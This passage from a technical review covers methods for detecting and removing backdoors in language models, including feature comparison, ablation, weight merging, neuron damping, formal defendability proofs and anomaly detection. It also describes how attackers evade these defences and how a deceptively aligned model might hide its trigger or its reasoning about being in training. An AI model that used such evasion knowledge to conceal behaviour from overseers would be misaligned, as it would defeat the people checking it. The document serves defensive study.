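Sparse autoencoders allow a more readable comparison. A researcher can run triggered and ordinary prompts through a model, compare each feature's average activation on the two sets, and look at the largest differences. *LLM Forensics* (2026) made comparisons of this kind in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that continued English text in French or German when given a fixed string. Some features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Switching off other features did suppress the change, and activating certain features produced French or German without the trigger.

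This comparison requires triggered prompts, so it can describe a backdoor in detail only after someone has found it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify the trigger without such prompts, assuming that the investigator already knows the harmful action. The trigger might be, for instance, a statement that the year is 2028. They looked for steering vectors that would make the model perform the action, then compared each vector with SAE features to see what concept it resembled. This recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

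*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. If this worked reliably, it would remove most of the need to interpret features, but a model that was deliberately concealing its behaviour might have a reason to give a false answer.

The table lists what a tester needs before starting and the largest language model in each set of experiments. The largest entry, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, so its total size overstates how much computation the method has had to handle.

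| Method | What the tester must have or assume | Largest model tested (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion (BAIT) | A fixed output for the backdoor; ordinary prompts | 8 billion, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size is not public |
| Haystack scanner | The weights; memorised poisoned data; a way to score the harmful output | 14 billion |
| Activation-matched finetuning | The weights; a clean reference model; test prompts that resemble the trigger | 9 billion |
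| Limited-parameter finetuning | Permission to fine-tune; examples of the suspected behaviour; a control model or control behaviours | 35 billion |
| SAE feature comparison | The weights; a trained SAE; prompts that contain the trigger | 8 billion |

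## Removing a behaviour and checking that it is gone

To repair a model, a developer has to locate the mechanism behind a behaviour, change it, measure the damage to other abilities, and test whether the behaviour returns. Researchers have made good progress on the first three steps but have done much less work on the last. That step matters because the sleeper agents' backdoors seemed to be gone after ordinary safety training but had survived it.

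### Locating the mechanism and replacing it

Lamparth and Reuel attempted an early repair of this kind in 2023. Their ablations suggested that the toy model's backdoor depended on its feed-forward modules. They then converted each module's output directly into scores for the next word and found that, after the trigger, only the first and third modules clearly pushed those scores towards negative words.

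If these modules really contained the backdoor, a much simpler part that kept only their main effect should reproduce it. The researchers built such a part with a technique they call principal component projection (PCP) ablation. They record a module's outputs on many inputs, subtract the average, and find the principal components, which are the directions along which the outputs vary most. They keep the first r directions, a₁ to aᵣ, each of length 1, and replace the module with

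f_PCP(h) = σ₁(a₁ · h)a₁ + … + σᵣ(aᵣ · h)aᵣ

where h is the vector that enters the module. The replacement measures how far h points along each direction, multiplies the result by a scaling factor σ, and outputs that much of the same direction. It ignores everything else in h. In matrix terms, it multiplies h by a matrix of rank r. The recorded outputs fix the directions, so the researchers can adjust only the scaling factors.

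In the toy model with two kinds of word, a single direction was enough. With the first feed-forward module replaced, 35 percent of the most likely words after the trigger were negative, the same as in the original model. Reducing the scaling factor to 0.6 of its fitted value lowered this to zero, and the model still continued ordinary strings of positive or negative words correctly. But it became worse at predicting text. Its validation loss (prediction error on held-out data) rose from 5.46 to 5.96. An untrained model had a loss of 7.97, so the edit undid about a fifth of the improvement from training.

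In a version with a third, neutral kind of word, the researchers reversed the sign of one scaling factor. The model then almost stopped following negative words with more negative words, but the trigger's effect grew stronger. The directions that carried the backdoor evidently also carried normal information about sentiment, so a developer could not simply delete them.

The repair of GPT-2 Medium was less complete. Lamparth and Reuel had trained it to write something highly toxic after the phrase "albert and james". They measured attack success as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to the model's output. This was 29 percent with the trigger and 3 percent without it. Replacing the second and third feed-forward modules with their average outputs lowered the rate with the trigger to 12 percent. PCP ablation with two directions per module could bring it to 19 percent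 or to 7 percent, depending on the scaling factors. Even at 7 percent, the trigger made toxic output several times as likely, because the edited model's rate on ordinary inputs was 1 percent. Validation loss rose from 3.25 to 3.34, equivalent to a 9 percent increase in perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word.

The developer does not need to know the trigger to use this method, but the trigger has to occur in the data used to record the activations. Someone also has to measure the behaviour on triggered inputs to choose the scaling factors.

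Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a backdoor's location depends on how the model was trained. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating single modules after the eighth layer had no significant effect. But freezing the feed-forward module in layer 13, 16 or 22 during training on the poisoned data weakened the backdoor about as much as freezing the one in layer 2. Attack success was between 12 and 14 percent in all four cases, with almost no change in validation loss. Lamparth and Reuel explain that freezing a module changes what the rest of the network can learn. So a developer can't assume that a mechanism found in one model will be in the same place after another training run.

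### Repairs for an unknown trigger

Latent adversarial training avoids the search for a trigger by disturbing the activations directly. A trigger has its effect by changing the activations inside the network, so a developer who can imitate that change does not need the words that cause it. The targeted form, from 2024, alternates between two steps:

1. find a small disturbance δ that makes the model give a chosen bad answer when its activations are h(x) + δ;
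2. change the model's weights so that it gives a good answer despite δ, while training on ordinary data to preserve its other abilities.

BEEAR, another method from 2024, looks for a single disturbance to the activations that produces the unwanted behaviour across many prompts. This makes sense if a trigger shifts the activations in roughly the same way whatever request comes with it. Both methods need examples of the unwanted behaviour and of the behaviour that should replace it, so the developer must already suspect what the model might do.

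Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, compared BEEAR with their own method. When an attack spread its trigger over several turns of a conversation, BEEAR reduced the attack's success rate from 38 to 8.5 percent on Llama 2, but only from 75 to 26 percent on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. BEEAR did much worse against an attack on text classifiers that requires several trigger words at once. On one of the two classification tasks, Llama 2 still gave the attacker's answer to 83 percent of triggered inputs. The chat results are a fairer measure of BEEAR, because Chen and colleagues had a rival method to promote and their own survey lists BEEAR as suitable only for models that generate text.

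Their method, Lethe, dilutes the backdoor by mixing the suspect model with a clean one. They assume that a customer has sent a base model and training data to an outside company, which returns a model the customer doesn't trust. The customer trains a clean copy of the base model on about 10 percent of the data, then merges the two models' weights. In its simplest form, the merge is a weighted average:

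θ_merged = t · θ_clean + (1 − t) · θ_suspect

Chen and colleagues normally used a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. Averaging should preserve the ordinary task, because both models have learned it, and weaken the backdoor, because only the suspect model has. Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of the prompt's main words to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger.

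Merging accounts for most of the reduction in attack success. On the emotion-classification task, the attack with several trigger words succeeded on every triggered input to Llama 2. Merging alone reduced the success rate to 12.9 percent, definitions alone to 98.2 percent, and the two together to 3.1 percent. Accuracy on clean inputs rose slightly, from 91.3 to 93.0 percent. Across the classification tests, Lethe kept attack success below 7 percent, and it usually had little effect on clean performance. One exception was a chat test in which DeepSeek-R1's clean score fell from 93 to 79 percent, although the attack had initially succeeded only 5 percent of the time.

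An attacker who expects this repair can prepare for it. Chen and colleagues simulated an attacker who trains a clean model in advance and subtracts its weights from the backdoored model, so that a later merge partly cancels the subtraction. Lethe still removed most of the effect, but attack success was 15.3 percent on Llama 2, compared with 3.1 percent for the ordinary attack, and 10.6 percent on DeepSeek-R1, compared with 1.2 percent.

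Dilution also requires a clean model with the same architecture. A company that trains its own systems could use an earlier checkpoint, but a dangerous behaviour might develop during the same training that gave the newer system its abilities. Averaging with the earlier checkpoint would then weaken both. A tenth of the data is enough to relearn how to label emotions, but probably not to restore abilities that took most of a frontier model's training to acquire.

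A different method, Locphylax, deliberately plants more backdoors. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, assume that the defender has a poisoned model and some clean training data, but knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. The defender trains the model to give a harmless fixed reply to two new triggers. During this training, an additional loss pulls together the last-layer activations for the two triggers. In simplified form, the defender minimises

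L = L_answers + α · L_cluster

where L_answers measures errors on clean and newly triggered examples, and L_cluster is the average squared distance of each triggered activation from the centres of both groups.

Lin and colleagues found that the old, unknown backdoor tends to move into the same region as the ones the defender plants. In one example, a Qwen2.5 model had learned to begin its answer with "Aha" when the prompt said "Current year: 2024". The defender planted two unrelated triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and the activations for all three gathered close together in the last layer. They attribute this to overwriting, in which the old trigger begins to produce the defender's fixed reply and its activations therefore come to resemble those for the new triggers. The defender then trains the model to give the correct answer when the two known triggers are present, and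 the correction carries over to the unknown one.

On a task of classifying film reviews, the method reduced average attack success from 95.6 to 5.9 percent on Mistral-7B, from about 95 to 2.9 percent on Llama 3 8B, and from 99.3 to 4.4 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on clean reviews did not fall. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left attack success at about 90 percent on Llama and Qwen. In the July 2026 ACL conference version, Lin and colleagues report average attack success of 4.41 percent across several benchmarks, but that figure equals the average of the three results above, which all come from the film-review task.

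Attack success counts only how often the model gives the attacker's output, but Locphylax first replaces that output with another abnormal reply, fixed by the defender. If the final correction failed, the old trigger might still produce that reply, and attack success would still be close to zero. Accuracy on triggered inputs would show this failure, but the clean accuracy reported alongside attack success would not.

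### Damping individual neurons

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* presents DeCNIP, which combines a search for triggers with a repair of individual neurons. It targets backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The search starts from three exclamation marks and changes one token at a time, looking for a string that makes the model respond to harmful prompts as it does to harmless ones. DeCNIP then compares each feed-forward neuron's average activation with and without the string. For positive activations, it selects neurons that meet both of these conditions:

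A_trigger − A_normal > η

(A_trigger − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

In some parts of the module, it also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by more than η. It multiplies the weights for all these neurons by a small number α. If α is zero, the neurons stop contributing, and if α is 1, nothing changes.

DeCNIP's repair damped about 0.1 percent of neurons. On five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attack success fell from an average of 65.2 percent to 2.9 percent for the triggers found by the search and 2.5 percent for the original triggers. The models kept about 97 percent of their performance, on average, on tests of conversation, programming and following instructions. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, attack success fell from 56.5 to 7.3 percent. Ordinary safety fine-tuning did nearly as well on two of the five smaller models, and on Gemma 2 it left attack success at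 2.1 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for DeCNIP on the triggers it detected. DeCNIP's clear advantage was on the two Llama models, where fine-tuning left attack success above 50 percent.

The threat model assumes that the defender does not know the trigger, but in the experiments the search accepted a string only if its success rate exceeded 90 percent of the original trigger's rate. A real defender would not know that rate and would have to choose a threshold some other way. The right amount of damping is also unclear, because the paper lists α as 0.01 in its settings but recommends 0.1 elsewhere. It also warns that very low values severely damage the model's abilities.

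Another doubt is that DeCNIP may have found general ways past the model's refusals rather than alternative triggers for the backdoor. Most of the strings it found are unreadable and unrelated to the original triggers, and its search closely follows GCG, a method for finding strings that make ordinary, unpoisoned models answer harmful requests. The repair could still be useful, since the original triggers also stopped working, but a low success rate might reflect stronger refusals in general, with the backdoor still partly in place.

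The researchers' own analysis of the repaired models gives some support to this possibility. The models refused harmful prompts both with and without the trigger, but they apparently still detected it. In the middle layers, prompts with the trigger still followed a different path from those without it, and the two paths converged only in the last layers.

The table summarises the repairs so far. The rows come from different attacks and definitions of success, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. The BEEAR and Lethe rows show results for the multi-turn chat attack on Llama 2.

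| Method | Models | Attack success before and after | Other abilities | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCP ablation | GPT-2 Medium | 29% → 7% | Perplexity up 9% | Data containing the trigger; a measure of its effect |
| BEEAR | Llama 2, 7B | 38% → 8.5% | Clean score 95% → 92% | Examples of unwanted and wanted behaviour |
| Lethe | Llama 2, 7B | 38% → 8% | Clean score 95% → 94% | The base model; some clean data |
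| Locphylax | Three models, 7–8B | About 95–99% → 3–6% | Clean accuracy unchanged or slightly higher | The weights; clean data for the task |
| DeCNIP | Five models, 7–9B | 65% → 3% | About 97% retained | The weights; harmful and harmless prompts; a threshold for accepting triggers |

### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

DeCNIP chooses neurons because they respond differently when a trigger is present. This is a reasonable start, but a part of the network that responds to a trigger may not cause the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics*, from September 2026, tested responding to the trigger and causing the behaviour separately. Its language-switching models had learned during pretraining to switch to French after "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and to German after another Latin-sounding phrase.

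The researchers trained SAEs on three places in the network: the outputs of the attention modules, the outputs of the feed-forward modules, and the residual stream, which is the running total to which every module adds its output. They compared triggered prompts with ordinary requests for translation and with samples of pretraining text. Without the translation requests, a feature that merely responded to French or to translation could have passed for a trigger detector. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision P, the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts, with recall R, the share of triggered prompts that activate it:

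F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1. To test whether the features controlled the behaviour, the researchers switched off up to ten of the highest-scoring features and measured how often the model still changed language. They also activated individual features on prompts without the trigger. The table shows the best results at each place in layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. The scores in a row can come from different SAEs.

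| Place in the network | Best F1 | Fall in French after ablation | Fall in German after ablation | French produced without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2 points | 1 point | 2% |
| Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 2 points | 4 points | 2% |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points | 92 points | 89% |

All three places contained features that identified the trigger perfectly or almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream gave useful control. Ablation with one residual-stream SAE reduced French continuations from 82 to 3 percent and German ones from 92 percent to zero. None of the residual-stream features in this comparison made the model produce German without the trigger, so showing that a feature can suppress a behaviour does not show that it can cause it.

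Gradient attribution is a quicker way to find the features that matter. It estimates how much a small change in a feature would affect the output, but it was misleading in the final layer. It ranked three features there among the most influential on most prompts, yet activating any of them produced French at most 3 percent of the time. Switching off all three slightly raised the share of French continuations, from 71 to 77 percent. Earlier layers had probably already determined that the output would be French, so these features reflected that result without controlling it.

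An SAE can also make a repair look successful by damaging the activations. The researchers pass the activations through the SAE before switching off any features, and its imperfect copy can lose the backdoor by itself. With two of the four residual-stream SAEs in this comparison, the French trigger stopped working before the researchers removed any features. To exclude such cases, they counted an ablation only if the model still changed language at least half the time with the SAE in place and all its features active.

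Even the successful ablations may be less selective than they appear. The best SAEs had a target of about one active feature per token, so switching off the feature that responds to the trigger may remove nearly everything the SAE has kept about that token. One feature could also produce French without the trigger, which is good evidence that it carried the instruction to change language. The evidence is weaker for German, where activation failed. In another run, ablation left 28 percent of continuations in French but returned only 47 percent to English, so about a quarter were classified as neither.

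To imitate an investigator who does not know the trigger, the researchers also trained SAEs on text that never contained it. Some of the resulting features could make the model produce French or German more than 90 percent of the time. But in those runs the SAE itself had already suppressed the backdoor, so these results could not count as repairs. In a later layer, where the test was valid, ablation reduced French from 75 to 39 percent and German from 92 to 39 percent. The researchers still used triggered prompts to select the features, so a truly blind search would probably do worse. They also tried SAEs on a 24-billion-parameter model, but the training did not converge reliably.

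A feature that detects the trigger is enough for monitoring, but it may be the wrong part to change when repairing the network. A good detector is therefore weak evidence that developers can remove the behaviour it detects.

### What a low success rate can hide

A small remaining success rate still matters if an attacker can try repeatedly. At DeCNIP's average of 2.9 percent, an attacker with 32 independent tries would have about a 61 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Tries on the same prompt are probably not independent, so the real figure could be lower, but the average alone isn't enough to tell how likely a repeated attack is to succeed.

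Finding zero failures in a test doesn't prove that the behaviour is gone either. Zero failures on the 100 prompts that *LLM Forensics* used for its ablations would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 percent, and zero on DeCNIP's 712 with a rate of about 0.4 percent. The repaired model may also behave differently in longer conversations, in other languages or on tasks that the test set doesn't include. Repairs can be uneven, too. After merging, Chen and colleagues' model refused to explain how to buy cocaine but still answered a question about which cars are easiest to steal. It refused the question about cars only after the researchers added definitions of "car" and "steal".

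Other triggers may also survive. Before any repair, the DeCNIP paper tested fragments of the original triggers on poisoned models. Llama 2 complied with 33 of 50 harmful requests when given the full trigger "Current year: 2024", and with 35 when given the fragment "t year: 2024". "Magic" worked on 18 requests, compared with 35 for the full trigger, "BadMagic". The comparison does not include a random string or an untriggered request, so some of this compliance may come from a general weakening of the model's refusals. The results are still a good reason to test more than the exact trigger. Adversarial training left the sleeper agents responding only to the exact trigger, but repairing another model could disable the known trigger and leave its variants active.

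Finally, a repair may suppress the mechanism without erasing it, as Nanda believes most unlearning methods do. Reducing a neuron to a tenth of its strength leaves its pattern of weights intact, and averaging two models can shrink a learned change but leave some of it in place. Testing only the repaired model would not show whether later fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back.

### A check that could expose a failed repair

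A good check should be designed to make the repair fail. It would add three tests to the usual measurements of attack success and general ability.

**Held-out triggers.** The developer should set aside some triggers before designing the repair, and not use them to locate the mechanism or choose any setting. These should include fragments, paraphrases and, if the backdoor responds to a topic, new examples of that topic. The developer should also search the repaired model for triggers from scratch, because the repair may change which strings work best. Holding out triggers is easiest with a planted backdoor. If a behaviour arose in ordinary training, nobody has a full list of triggers, and the developer can only hold out some of the situations in which it has appeared. No finite set of tests can guarantee that the behaviour is gone.

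To measure relearning speed, the developer fine-tunes the repaired model and a clean model on the same small number of backdoor examples and records how quickly each learns the behaviour. If the clean model needs 200 examples to reach 50 percent attack success and the repaired one needs 10, the repaired model has probably kept most of the mechanism. But it might also learn faster simply because it has produced that output before, so a fair comparison needs a third model that has learned the same output without the trigger. The developer should separately train the repaired model on harmless data and test the old trigger again.

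A developer who damps 1,000 neurons to remove a backdoor should compare the result with random controls, which damp many random sets of 1,000 neurons from the same layers with similarly strong activations. Strongly active neurons are likely to matter for many purposes, so damping any large group of them could disrupt a backdoor. If the random sets reduce attack success almost as much, the developer has weakened the model but has not located the mechanism. For an SAE feature, a suitable control removes an equally large part of the activation in a random direction. Switching off a random feature would be too weak a control, because most features are inactive on any given token and removing an inactive feature changes nothing.

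This table applies the three tests to each work's main results.

| Work | Held-out triggers | Relearning speed | Random controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | No | No | Partly: an edit to a different module |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes: the repair never uses the trigger | No | Partly: random words in place of definitions |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes: the planted triggers differ from the original | No | No |
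| DeCNIP | Partly: the original trigger's success rate set the search threshold | No | No, but a comparison with other pruning methods |
| *LLM Forensics* | No: the same phrase for each language throughout | No | No, but a check of the SAE with all features active |

As a partial control, Lamparth and Reuel replaced an attention module in the toy model in the same way as the feed-forward modules and varied its scaling factors even more. The backdoor hardly weakened, which supports their claim about where it was. In Chen and colleagues' partial control, random words left attack success on Llama 2 at 98 to 100 percent for three attacks, compared with 94 to 98 percent for dictionary definitions. The definitions therefore had a real but very small effect when used without merging.

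None of the five works met the full standard, and none includes the relearning test in its main results. The test would not have been expensive, since most of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and the researchers already had the poisoned data. Locphylax, Lethe and DeCNIP show that developers can greatly reduce a planted behaviour without being told its trigger, usually with little loss of ability. But they do not establish whether the behaviour is gone from the weights or only harder to set off.

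## What can be proved about detecting and removing backdoors

A detector that scores perfectly on planted backdoors has been shown to work only on those backdoors. An attacker who knows the method can design a backdoor to evade it, as the GRASP attack did with trigger inversion. Roughly, a guarantee would mean that a certain method succeeds with at least a stated probability against every backdoor an attacker could plant in a certain kind of model, including backdoors nobody has built yet. More experiments can't establish this, because nobody can sample from attacks that people haven't thought of. A proof can, but only for precisely defined models and attackers.

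### A game between attacker and defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, defines such a guarantee for monitoring. It focuses on monitoring because discovering a backdoor can be infeasible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* had already proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient method can find by examining the model.

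The definition is a game about functions that map n-bit strings to 0 or 1. Both the clean function f and the backdoored function g must belong to a fixed class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f.
2. Chance selects a trigger t from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows t, chooses a backdoored function g such that g(t) ≠ f(t), but Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D.
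4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives f with a random input or g with the trigger. The defender must work out which.

The defender sees the function's complete description and can check its answers on random inputs from D. The attacker knows the defender's method. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. A defender who guesses wins half the time.

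### A case worked by hand

Let F contain every function that returns 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all the others. With n = 10 there are 1,024 possible inputs, all equally likely under D. The attacker picks a function f that returns 1 at input a, and t is then chosen at random. Unless t equals a, f returns 0 at t, so g must be the one function in F that returns 1 at t. g differs from f at two inputs, a and t, so the attacker may use it if ε is at least 2/1,024, or about 0.2 percent.

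The defender can raise the alarm whenever the function returns 1. A clean function returns 1 on a random input with probability 1/1,024. A backdoored function returns 1 on its trigger, except in the 1 case in 1,024 where t = a. The defender therefore wins about 99.9 percent of the time.

Suppose the attacker can see t before choosing f. They choose an f that returns 1 at t, and a g that returns 1 at some other, random input. Either way, the defender receives a function that returns 1 at a random input, along with an unrelated input, so no method can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. This is why the trigger is selected after f but before g. Real attackers choose their own triggers, so the theorems below cover a weaker attacker than a company might face.

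### Flexible classes are harder to defend

The defender won the first version because the class is so rigid that an attacker who wanted a 1 at the trigger had no choice about the rest of the function. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, it contains a function that gives those answers. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. In the example, d is 1 because any single input can receive either answer, but no function returns 1 on two inputs.

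For a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence lies between

1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε

except that it never falls below ½, since the defender can always guess. Defence is reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d, and it can fail completely when ε reaches 1/(d − 1).

The upper limit comes from a simple attack. Suppose F shatters 11 inputs and ε is 0.01. The attacker gives ten of them a probability of 0.01 each and the eleventh a probability of 0.9, then sets the answers on the ten at random. If the randomly chosen trigger is one of the ten, the attacker reverses that answer and changes nothing else. The answers are still random afterwards, so the defender can only guess. If the trigger is the eleventh, changing its answer would exceed ε, so the defender wins. The defender's overall chance of winning is 0.9 + 0.1 × ½, or 95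 percent.

The lower limit comes from a defence based on learning. The defender collects the function's answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and uses them to predict its answer on the suspicious input. Because g so rarely differs from f, a sample of this size has at most a one-in-five chance of including a changed answer, so the prediction usually reflects the clean function. If the function's real answer differs from the prediction, that is evidence of a backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

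These limits are discouraging for large networks. A class of networks with billions of adjustable weights could well have a VC dimension of a billion. The proven defence would then reach 99 percent confidence only if the backdoor changed fewer than one answer in a trillion. If it could change one in a billion, the defender could do no better than guess against a worst-case attacker.

### What an efficient defender can do

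The learning defence also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method can defend it whenever ε is less than one over some polynomial in n and 1/δ. They compare this with a standard definition of learning, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples of any function in the class to produce a close approximation with high probability. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the fast learning algorithm to make the predictions.

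An efficiently defendable class of functions need not be efficiently learnable, at least when all programs can consult a shared random function. One example is a class of functions with random answers. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, which is too many for a valid backdoor, yet no efficient algorithm can learn them. The researchers also give a version in which each function has one specially coded exception. This makes backdoors possible, but the defender only has to check whether the input is the exception. The researchers admit that this is contrived, and they know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

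Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The defender runs the suspicious input through the tree, counts the bits checked, and raises the alarm if there are too many. This works when all inputs are equally likely, because each further check halves the share of inputs that follow the same path. If an input matches t on every bit that f and g check when given t, the two trees disagree on that input too. Such inputs can make up at most ε of the total, so at least one of the trees must check many bits of t. That tree is probably g, because t is random and a small tree seldom sends a random input down a long path. For trees with at most 100 leaves and ε below one in 100 million, a defender who raises the alarm at 14 or more bits wins at least 99 percent of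 the time.

The result on decision trees is the closest of these to targeted inspection. The defender follows a single path and does not need to understand the rest of the tree, but the guarantee covers every attacker that the game allows. So a guarantee does not always require understanding the whole model. Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it exploits the way the function computes its answer, as this one does.

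The idea is hard to extend even to formulas made of AND and OR gates. A defender might look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs, but Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats this test. It differs from the clean formula on only one input, the trigger, yet each gate receives each possible combination of its inputs on at least an eighth of random inputs to the formula. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a part that is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise. A defender may therefore need to find the right description of a computation before anything in it looks unusual. Researchers hope that sparse autoencoders will provide such descriptions for networks.

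Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of polynomial-size circuits, which can carry out any efficient computation on inputs of a given length, is not efficiently defendable if two cryptographic tools exist. The first is a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is an obfuscator that rewrites a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with identical behaviour it came from. With these tools, an attacker can change a circuit's output on a single input and hide the change so well that no efficient defender does much better than guessing. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win, because ε is 1/2ⁿ here, far smaller than 1/d.

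This result does not favour the ambitious programme over the pragmatic one. Someone who tried to explain the entire circuit would face the same barrier, unless they used an infeasible amount of computation or had information about how the attacker built it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor can sometimes be removed without being detected. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The approach builds on work from the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n (wrapping round to zero at n, as a clock does at 12) but gives wrong answers on 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then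 uses it to add the two results. The u cancels out. All three answers are right at least 55 percent of the time, so the user can repeat the process with new values of u and take the most common result, without finding out where the program fails.

The errors a backdoor causes are not scattered at random, so Goldwasser and colleagues need a more careful version. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function, and the defender wants a safe answer for an input that the attacker may have chosen. The defender ignores the model's answer to that input and picks two other inputs on a straight line through it, so that each, taken alone, is uniformly random. The model is accurate on nearly all random inputs, so both answers are probably accurate. If they are, and the model returns 7 at a distance of 2 and 11 at a distance of 4 in the same direction, the answer at the original input must be 3.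 The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the results.

This needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables. But extending the line magnifies small errors. With 1,000 variables, the model must be accurate to within 1/20,000 on most inputs to guarantee that the final answer is within 1 of the right value. A similar result holds for polynomials, but the accuracy requirement becomes far stricter as the degree rises.

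Defenders can also produce an entire clean model for certain functions of bits, including shallow decision trees. These functions are sums of a limited number of simple patterns, each with a substantial weight. A model that lacked one of the patterns would be less accurate than the method requires, so even a backdoored model must contain them all. The defender recovers the list of patterns from the suspect model and re-estimates their weights from trustworthy data.

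In each case, the repaired model is guaranteed to behave almost exactly like one from a clean source that the defender has specified without using the suspect model. It may still make mistakes, but the attacker has almost no influence over them.

The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of examples. It also requires the correct answers to be close to a function of the right kind, on inputs with a known distribution. This second condition is a substantive assumption, and the proof holds only if the attacker cannot interfere with it. Without some such structure, cleaning a model can provably take as much data as training a new one.

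The two theories assume different opponents, so neither result simply improves on the other.

| | Detecting the trigger | Removing without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the dangerous input | Chance | The attacker |
| Source of the data and the correct function | The attacker | Nature |
| What the defender can examine | The function's full description | Only the function's answers |
| What the defender must produce | An alarm | A safe answer or a clean model |

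### From mathematical functions to trained networks

The guarantees for removal do not apply to large language models. A defender can reconstruct a point on a line from other points on it, but nobody knows how to reconstruct the right response to "write a login page" from the responses to several random requests. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether broader kinds of function that are common in real data have the necessary structure, and whether a defender could do better by using the model's weights. Lethe, which merges a suspect model with a clean one, also removes backdoors without finding the trigger, but it is supported by experiments rather than a proof.

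The impossibility results show that an attacker can build a backdoor that defeats every efficient defender, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce one. They are most relevant to a company that receives a model from a supplier it does not trust. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that training would arrive at their cryptographic construction, but much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in some looser sense. A developer also has the training data and a record of the training process. That record might help the developer detect a backdoor, just as the attacker's secret key would make detection easy in the cryptographic construction.

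The random trigger is the weak point of the analogy with deceptive alignment, because there is no reason to think ordinary training would produce a trigger that resembles a random choice. The learning defence is especially doubtful for deceptive alignment, because the defender would be using a process similar to the one that produced the deception. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences. A method that could recognise the computation a model uses to determine that it is in training should work whether an attacker or ordinary training put that computation there.

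### Watching for unusual mechanisms

Mechanistic anomaly detection attempts to do this in real networks. The developer records how a model processes a set of trusted inputs, and a detector then flags new inputs that the model processes differently, even if its answers look normal. Unlike a probe, the detector needs no examples of the bad behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models.

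Many detectors compare activations, which an attacker can train a model to disguise. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead uses influence functions, which estimate how much particular examples contribute to a model's output. The method flags an input if a set of trusted examples does not account for the output. It had an AUROC of at least 98 percent across several types of language-model backdoor, even where disguised activations defeated other detectors. The researchers think it works because an anomalous output depends mainly on changes to the weights that hardly affect normal behaviour.

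This is a strong result on planted backdoors, but the evidence for other kinds of anomaly is preliminary. In image models, the method could also pick out images unlike the trusted ones. That may be a drawback in use, since a public service receives unusual but harmless inputs all the time. The detector would also treat a deceptively aligned model's reasoning about whether it is in training as normal if the model was already reasoning this way when it processed the trusted inputs.

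### Estimating the probability of a rare output

A developer could also leave the trigger unidentified and ask how likely the bad output is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study how to estimate

Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ], for x drawn from D

where M is the model and C is a test that returns 1 if the output is bad. They are interested in probabilities far too small to measure by sampling.

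The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers, and random strings of tokens as inputs. An output counted as "bad" if the model's top prediction was a particular token. The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions to measure the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

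One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If the inputs that produce the output are 1,000 times as common as before, and 1 percent of samples produce it, its estimated probability under the original distribution is 0.01/1,000, or one in 100,000.

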